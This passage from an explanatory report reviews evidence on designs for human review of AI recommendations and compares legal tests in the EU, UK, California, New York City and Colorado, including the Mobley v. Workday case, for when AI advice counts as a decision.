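Across all the questions, though, forcing made no detectable difference to accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of them, so a 19-point gain on those questions should have raised overall accuracy by almost 5 points. Accuracy in finding the right ingredient rose only 1 point (57% against 56%). This implies that people lost about 5 points on the questions where the AI was right, because they also rejected some good advice.

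The same design would do worse with a more accurate AI. If the AI were right 95% of the time and the two effects stayed the same, forcing would lower overall accuracy by about 4 points. An organisation should measure how a new review design affects decisions both when the AI is right and when it is wrong, because a fall in deference alone doesn't show whether decisions have improved.

Later tests of forcing have had mixed results. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study of diabetes prediction in which explanations with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric judgements of violence risk. They failed particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding thinking.

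In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each plan, one had to consider what would happen if a step changed, one did both, and one did neither. The assumptions group accepted faulty work least often and the what-if group most often, but neither differed clearly from the group that did no exercise. Doing both exercises didn't help. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group gave less accurate feedback than the group that did no exercise. Participants rated the what-if questions as more helpful, so user satisfaction is a poor way to choose between such exercises.

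### Arguments for both sides, or evidence alone

A system can give less direct advice instead of slowing the reviewer down. It might argue for each possible answer, or present the evidence and leave the conclusion to the reviewer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes Miller's proposal for "evaluative AI", which combines the two. The system lists the evidence for and against every option and recommends none. A credit officer might see the steady income and the unexplained deposit side by side, with no green label.

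There is little direct evidence for two-sided arguments. In the exploratory result from *Confirmation bias*, they improved accuracy on questions where the AI's own guess was wrong. An organisation also needs to know how they affect accuracy when the AI's guess is right, since the second argument could lead people to reject a right answer.

In the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, some physicians saw a single recommended treatment, some saw two or three options to consider, and some saw one to three options to avoid. The researchers expected the less direct formats to leave more room for independent reasoning, but the results were disappointing.

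| What the AI showed | Physicians who chose an optimal treatment |
|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% |
| Nothing | 47.1% |

The only difference clearly larger than chance was between giving one recommendation and listing options to avoid. No format differed reliably from giving no advice. Listing options also did not produce the hoped-for independence. Physicians chose one of the options to consider 38.5% of the time, whereas they chose the same treatments 15.6% of the time without AI. They followed poor options about as readily as good ones. One physician called it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

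A single recommendation may be easier to challenge than a list because it gives the physician one plan to check against the patient's case and adjust. A list takes longer to read and can look complete when the best treatment is missing. These physicians saw options without full arguments for each, so the experiment doesn't rule out Miller's proposal.

The choice of test cases also matters, because a hospital that tested its review design on typical patients could miss the situations where doctors most need to disagree with the AI. On the records of 6,928 past patients, the same AI's recommendations had better estimated outcomes than the treatments doctors had given. That advantage disappeared in complex cases, which were the kind used in the experiment.

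Evidence is most useful when reviewers can check it quickly. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem. A link to the exact line of a bank statement meets that condition, but a link to a 40-page file probably doesn't.

### A blind second reviewer

A second reviewer who can't see the AI's answer or the first reviewer's decision can't defer to either. Their judgement is useful to the extent that their mistakes differ from those of the AI and the first reviewer. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Combining human and AI diagnoses gave more accurate results than using either alone, because people and AI systems tended to make different errors.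 The researchers combined the answers afterwards, so no doctor had to decide whether to trust the AI.

The main drawback of blind review is the staff time it takes. Suppose a system makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and a blind reviewer working alone would make 150. If their mistakes are unrelated, their answers differ on 185 cases and are both wrong on about 8. A third person, as accurate as the reviewer, settles the 185 and gets about 28 of them wrong. This leaves about 35 mistakes instead of 50, but requires 1,185 readings. At four minutes a reading, preventing each mistake takes more than five hours of work.

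In practice, the process may prevent fewer than that, because cases that are hard for the system are often hard for people too. In the MIT experiment, people who couldn't see the AI's estimate were more accurate on statements where the AI was confident, which suggests that those statements were easier for both.

### Equal effort to accept and reject

Removing the extra work of rejecting a recommendation is easy, and the effort of checking is a good reason to do it. But an equal number of clicks doesn't make the effort equal, because a reviewer who clicks "modify" must work out a different answer, while one who clicks "confirm" is finished. Asking every reviewer to enter the risk level or the amount in a blank field makes the effort more equal, though it slows routine approvals.

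Defaults can also tilt a review towards one outcome. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a simulated review of court cases with a ten-minute limit. If time ran out before participants had decided whether a legal requirement was met, the software marked it as met. In a real court, this rule would favour approval whenever staff were slow. Returning unfinished cases to the queue would avoid this but cause delays.

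*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that software record who supplied an estimate, which source supports each claim and what the human challenged. The paper warns that software can require all these fields without improving anyone's judgement, and that a completed checklist can hide a poor review. It recommends that managers assess the quality of the entries and the time they take, and let staff suspend the process when evidence is missing.

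### Routine volume and rare high stakes

The court staff who check default judgments typically spend about four minutes on a case. An extra minute per case to record a first view would raise their workload by a quarter, or about 167 hours over 10,000 cases. A committee that decides a few times a year whether to close a hospital ward could spend an extra day on each decision with little effect on its workload.

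However, the committee can't use the MIT method. The researchers used 45,030 judgements to estimate where people outperform the AI, and the committee will never have enough comparable decisions. It has to rely on independent judgement, while an office with a large caseload can rely more on measurement.

| Design | High-volume routine task | Rare high-stakes decision |
|---|---|---|
| Software decides confident cases | Good if mistakes are reversible and staff keep checking a sample | Unsuitable, with too few cases to set a cut-off |
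| Person judges first | On a random sample | On every case |
| Forced pause or questions | Poor value until a local test shows a gain | Cheap, but unproven |
| Arguments for both sides | Usually too slow | Worth trying when values or facts are in dispute |
| Evidence without a recommendation | Good if staff can check it in seconds | Good, after a separate search for missing evidence |
| Blind second reviewer | On a sample, or where a mistake would be costly | On every case |
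| Equal effort | On every case | On every case, with written reasons either way |

Fatigue is a bigger danger in routine work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks and rotation between tasks, which still help when reviewers don't notice their own attention slipping. For AI agents, they suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all the changes together, so reviewers face fewer, more meaningful approvals. In high-stakes work, they would keep the reviewer's role separate from that of anyone who benefits from approval. They accept that people may dislike designs that reduce over-reliance, and that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance.

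Field evidence best supports dividing the work between software and people, which produced good results in the MASAI mammography trial and the Philippine hiring experiment. But a person still read every scan and reviewed every interview, so neither trial supports the MIT policy of letting software decide cases alone.

The evidence on how to present advice comes mostly from simulated tasks. Everett et al. and Sivaraman et al. tested practising doctors, but on written cases with no patient at risk. Buçinca et al. used paid online participants. The argument for equal effort rests on reasoning about incentives. The Dane County bail study took place in live hearings, but it varied only whether the judge saw the recommendation. A court could test the order in the same way, by randomising whether the judge records a provisional decision before seeing the recommendation.

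## Where the law separates advice from decision

An organisation can have legal reasons to call an AI system advisory. In several jurisdictions, people can demand an explanation, a human review or an opt-out only if software made a decision about them or influenced it strongly enough. Legislators and courts disagree about when software that influences a decision before a human signs it should be treated as having made the decision.

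As in the earlier hiring example, suppose software scores 1,000 applicants and a recruiter opens the top 80 files and sees each applicant's score. The recruiter reads the 40th-ranked applicant's file and rejects that person. Nobody opens the 300th-ranked applicant's file, and that applicant gets a rejection email when the recruiter closes the vacancy. The laws below treat these two rejections differently.

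### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent.

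If "solely" is read literally, an organisation could avoid Article 22 by having someone sign at the end. The Court of Justice of the European Union made that harder in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated the probability that a loan applicant would repay, and a lender then refused the loan. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had arrived at the score, it described its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract.

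The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant couldn't use the GDPR's rules on automated decisions to get an explanation from SCHUFA, which knew how the score worked. The lender would have to explain a calculation it usually didn't understand.

The Court set no threshold for "draws strongly". It relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases, but this doesn't measure how much the score influenced the lender. The lender might have refused most of those applicants based on their accounts alone, and a refused borrower has no way to find out whether the score changed the outcome.

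The applicant ranked 300th has a strong case under Article 22, because only the score affected the rejection. The applicant ranked 40th would have to show that the recruiter drew strongly on the score. SCHUFA is also less certain to apply when the same organisation calculates the score and makes the decision, because the applicant can then ask that organisation to explain both.

### The EU AI Act

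The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, classifies a system as high-risk according to its intended purpose, largely regardless of who makes the decision. Its list of high-risk purposes includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement "has no effect" on the classification. In one of the draft's examples, a tool that ranks candidates is high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because its rankings are a primary input to the decision.

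Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act exempts a listed system from high-risk classification if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions or prepares for an assessment. The Commission reads these exemptions narrowly. Software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for can qualify, but software that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" can't, because the label is a judgement about the case. A tool that shows an official the relevant legal provisions may be preparatory, while one that recommends an outcome is not. A vendor can't make a ranking system exempt by splitting it into modules that each appear to qualify, because the Commission would assess them together.

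The draft even covers some of the work done before a human reviews the case. It exempts a tool that writes a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications. The exemption doesn't apply if the tool chooses the qualifications itself, because that choice affects who can get the job.

None of the exemptions applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work, as most candidate rankings do. But the credit category covers only natural persons, so it excludes a system that scores a company's accounts for a business loan. Much of a credit officer's work on company loans would therefore fall outside the high-risk rules.

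For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. Awareness may not be enough, since participants in the résumé experiment followed biased recommendations even when they thought poorly of them. Article 14 doesn't name the opposite fault, trusting one's own information too much, which was the main fault among reviewers in the MIT fact-checking experiment.

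Employers don't have to comply with these rules yet. National Law Review reports that an amending law, the AI Omnibus (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), came into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the start date for high-risk systems in employment, credit and similar areas from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Commission has promised final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, but these will interpret the Act and won't be law themselves. Until December 2027, a job applicant whom an AI system ranks 300th has to rely mainly on the GDPR and discrimination law.

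### The United Kingdom

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new safeguards have been in force since 5 February 2026. Organisations may now let software alone make significant decisions in more circumstances, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person affected about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

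The Act permits more automation, and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told a parliamentary committee that it had helped to "decimate" people's protection against automated decisions, Computer Weekly reports. But the Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", so a token signature doesn't take a decision outside the safeguards. Anyone applying this definition has to consider how far the decision depends on profiling. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement, which could make the test stricter or looser. British courts may take SCHUFA into account but don't have to follow it.

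*Humans in the lead* (2026), a legal analysis published by LOTI, London's local-government technology office, concludes that human review should be timely, meaningful and competent. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it. Thirty employers are too few to estimate how common this is nationally, but the finding suggests that an employer's own description of its process is weak evidence of meaningful human review.

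In a report of 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights said that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop isn't enough (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. A reviewer who sees the recommendation first may struggle to meet this standard, however carefully they read the file. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and enough time to act on a different view.

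The committee's recommendations, which include a new AI Bill, have no legal force. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* notes that the government's deadline to respond has passed without any commitments.

Public officials also have an older duty that doesn't depend on whether software made the decision. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, Lord Diplock considered whether a minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Samiul Huq argues that this duty of inquiry applies to officials who rely on AI advice. If that is right, an official can act unlawfully by accepting an AI summary without checking it, even if the official made the final decision.

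Huq's argument matters most for summaries, which data protection law handles poorly. A caseworker who reads a summary and thinks hard about it has clearly been involved, but may not have taken reasonable steps to learn the facts if the summary left out the claimant's second address. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) also covers public law separately from data protection.

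Courts generally let officials decide how far to inquire, however, and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought the inquiry sufficient. An official who relied on a well-tested tool for a routine case would probably be safe, but one who kept using a tool after learning that it often left out key facts would be in a weaker position. The duty to inquire binds public bodies exercising public functions, so it wouldn't help an applicant rejected by a private company.

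### California and New York City

California's privacy regulator has rules on automated decision-making technology that took effect in January 2026. Businesses already using the technology for significant decisions, including hiring and lending, must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces, or "substantially replaces", human decision-making. A person's involvement takes a decision outside the rules only if that person

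- knows how to interpret the output,
- analyses it together with any other relevant information, and
- has the authority to change the decision.

The recruiter probably meets these conditions for the applicant ranked 40th but not for the one ranked 300th. Earlier drafts of the rules would also have covered technology that substantially facilitated a human decision, which could have included both applicants' cases, but the regulator dropped that wording. Even when the rules cover a decision, an employer can refuse to let applicants opt out of some hiring tools if the tools work as intended and don't unlawfully discriminate.

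Since October 2025, California's employment-discrimination regulations have covered systems that make a decision or facilitate a human one. A ranking tool can therefore be advisory for the purposes of an opt-out and still be subject to the state's discrimination rules.

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to hiring tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. Employers who use such a tool must have had it independently audited for bias within the past year, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Under the city's rules, the law applies only when the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds.

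An employer could therefore read all 1,000 files, weight the score at 30% and experience and an interview at 35% each, and the law would not cover the tool. But if the candidates have nearly identical experience and interview ratings, the score still determines who gets the job, despite having the smallest weight. The law does apply in the shortlist example, because the score alone removed 920 applicants.

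The penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but enforcement has been weak. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

Outsiders can't easily check compliance because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues found that 18 of 391 employers had published a bias audit. They couldn't tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, since employers also publish no audit when they use no tool or believe their tool has too little influence for the law to apply.

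### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but repealed and replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) says that date depends on the attorney general finishing the required rules, but the Act's commencement clause contains no such condition. A pending legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could also delay the Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

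The Act covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, which the Act says it can do by constraining, ranking, scoring or recommending. This test comes closer than the others to exercised influence, and a decision can still fall within it when a recruiter has read the file carefully. The attorney general may add presumptions and examples, which will matter a lot because it is hard to establish that an output affected the outcome for one applicant.

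The definition excludes tools that an individual uses solely to summarise, organise, translate or draft information for human review of administrative processing. A separate exclusion covers tools that summarise or present information without producing a score, ranking or other inference that materially influences the result. These exclusions mean that employers do not have to notify applicants about every translation tool, but they probably also cover a tool whose summary leaves out a decisive fact.

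Applicants must receive notice that the employer uses the technology. If they are rejected, the employer has 30 days to explain the decision and the technology's role in plain language. They can then ask for "meaningful human review", which the employer must provide as far as is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must

- have authority to change the decision,
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available,
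- have training for the review,
- not default to the system's output, and
- have enough information to understand the output's purpose, limits and main factors.

This definition is fuller than the British one, but it applies to a review after rejection, so the original recruiter doesn't have to meet it. Applicants can't sue under the Act itself. The attorney general enforces it and must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation where a fix is possible. The legislature appropriated $46,190 for this work in the 2026–27 financial year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

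### Mobley v. Workday

Discrimination law can apply to AI screening without a special statute. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after many unsuccessful applications to employers that used its hiring platform. Workday argues that its customers make the decisions. The case is difficult for Mobley because the employers that rejected applicants may not know how the software ranked them, and Workday, which knows how the software works, did not issue the rejections.

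In 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday could be the employers' "agent". According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, she found it plausible that customers had delegated their traditional work of rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday. Because this test depends on what the employer delegated, the claim could succeed even if a human made the final choice among the candidates Workday advanced. Lin ruled only on whether the allegations were sufficient and did not decide whether they were true.

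In May 2025 Lin provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over join a collective age claim in the case, and more than 15,000 have done so. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that on 22 June 2026 she allowed claims under California law to go ahead, including for applicants outside the state. She also refused to dismiss a claim that the software uses signs such as gaps in employment as proxies for disability. In July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she denied Workday an immediate appeal on whether applicants can bring claims over the age-related effects of a neutral-looking practice.

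Workday asked the court on 10 November 2026 to break up the age collective and to refuse wider class claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the company called itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions" in dispute. Workday argued that each employer configures the software differently, so a court could judge delegation only one job at a time. It also said there was no evidence that its AI had scored most of the people who joined the collective. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

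On the question of influence, Workday points out that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is a fair objection to treating a rejection as evidence of AI screening, but it doesn't show that the features had no influence, because most applications fail anyway. A useful comparison would need rejection rates for similar applicants at both groups of employers, or records of each applicant's score.

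Employers may not be able to blame the vendor either. Mills reports that a Connecticut law in force since 1 October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. Colorado's Act has a similar rule and divides fault between developers and the businesses that use their systems. It also voids contract terms that would make one party pay for the other's discrimination.

### The shortlist under each test

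| Test | Position in December 2026 | Ranked 300th, file never opened | Ranked 40th, file read |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | Very probably an automated decision | Only if the recruiter drew strongly on the score |
| EU AI Act | Duties start on 2 December 2027 | High-risk system | High-risk system |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | In force | Very probably solely automated | Outside if the recruiter's involvement was meaningful |
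| California privacy rules | In force, with compliance due by 1 January 2027 | Covered | Outside if the recruiter met the three conditions |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | In force | Covered | Covered, because the same tool set the cut-off |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Covered | Covered if the score was more than trivial and affected the outcome |
| Agency theory in *Mobley* | No final ruling | Strong argument that the employer delegated the rejection | Weaker argument |

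The legal tests mostly give the same result when nobody has opened the applicant's file, but their results differ when a recruiter has read it. The evidence on human review suggests that the second case matters too, because a recruiter can read a file and still follow the AI system's score.

The results change again if the software summarises each application instead of ranking it. Colorado would probably exclude the tool, and New York's law covers only tools that produce an output such as a score, classification or recommendation. Under the British test, a recruiter who read all 1,000 summaries would appear thoroughly involved. The EU draft is less clear, because one of its examples of a narrow procedural task is exempt only if the software doesn't filter out or hide documents. If the employer were a public body exercising a public function, the *Tameside* duty might also apply.

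### A bright-line rule or a test of substance

A bright-line rule is easy to apply before anyone uses the system, and it does not require anyone to prove what a recruiter was thinking. An employer can read the product manual to establish that a tool ranks candidates, and a regulator can confirm this without watching recruiters work.

If the presence of a person were enough to make a decision human, the recruiter could meet that test for every rejection by clicking through all 1,000 files in 20 minutes, the average pace of Cigna's doctors. The AI Act classifies a system by its function, so adding a nominal reviewer doesn't change the classification.

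A rule that draws the line by function ignores how much influence the system has. The bail tool in Dane County had only a small influence on the judge, but such a rule would impose the same duties on it as on a tool that a court followed blindly. Vendors would also have a reason to redesign a ranking as something the rule doesn't list, such as a persuasive summary.

A test of substance can cover reviewers who blindly follow the AI or are swayed by its summary, and it gives organisations a reason to improve their reviews. But it can classify the same tool differently depending on who uses it. Some physicians rewrite most of an AI-drafted note and others barely change it, so a drafting system might be the real author for one doctor and an assistant for another, and the vendor can't know which when it sells the product.

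Proving that a review was meaningful is also expensive, and the organisation holds most of the evidence. Crick cites Green's 2022 review of 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Green argued that such policies often assume people can do things that the evidence suggests they can't do reliably, and that the policies can give false reassurance about flawed systems. A court could make the same mistake if it accepts a training certificate and a written procedure as proof of meaningful review.

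The two approaches can apply at different stages. A functional rule suits duties that come before use, such as notice, testing and record-keeping, because there are no reviews to examine yet. A test of substance suits disputes about a particular rejection, provided the organisation has to prove that its review was real. Colorado's Act partly follows this pattern. It requires businesses to keep, for three years, the records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance, and gives version identifiers, changelogs and notes on changes made to reduce risk as examples. But it does not specifically mention records of what the reviewer opened or whether they had formed a view before seeing the score.
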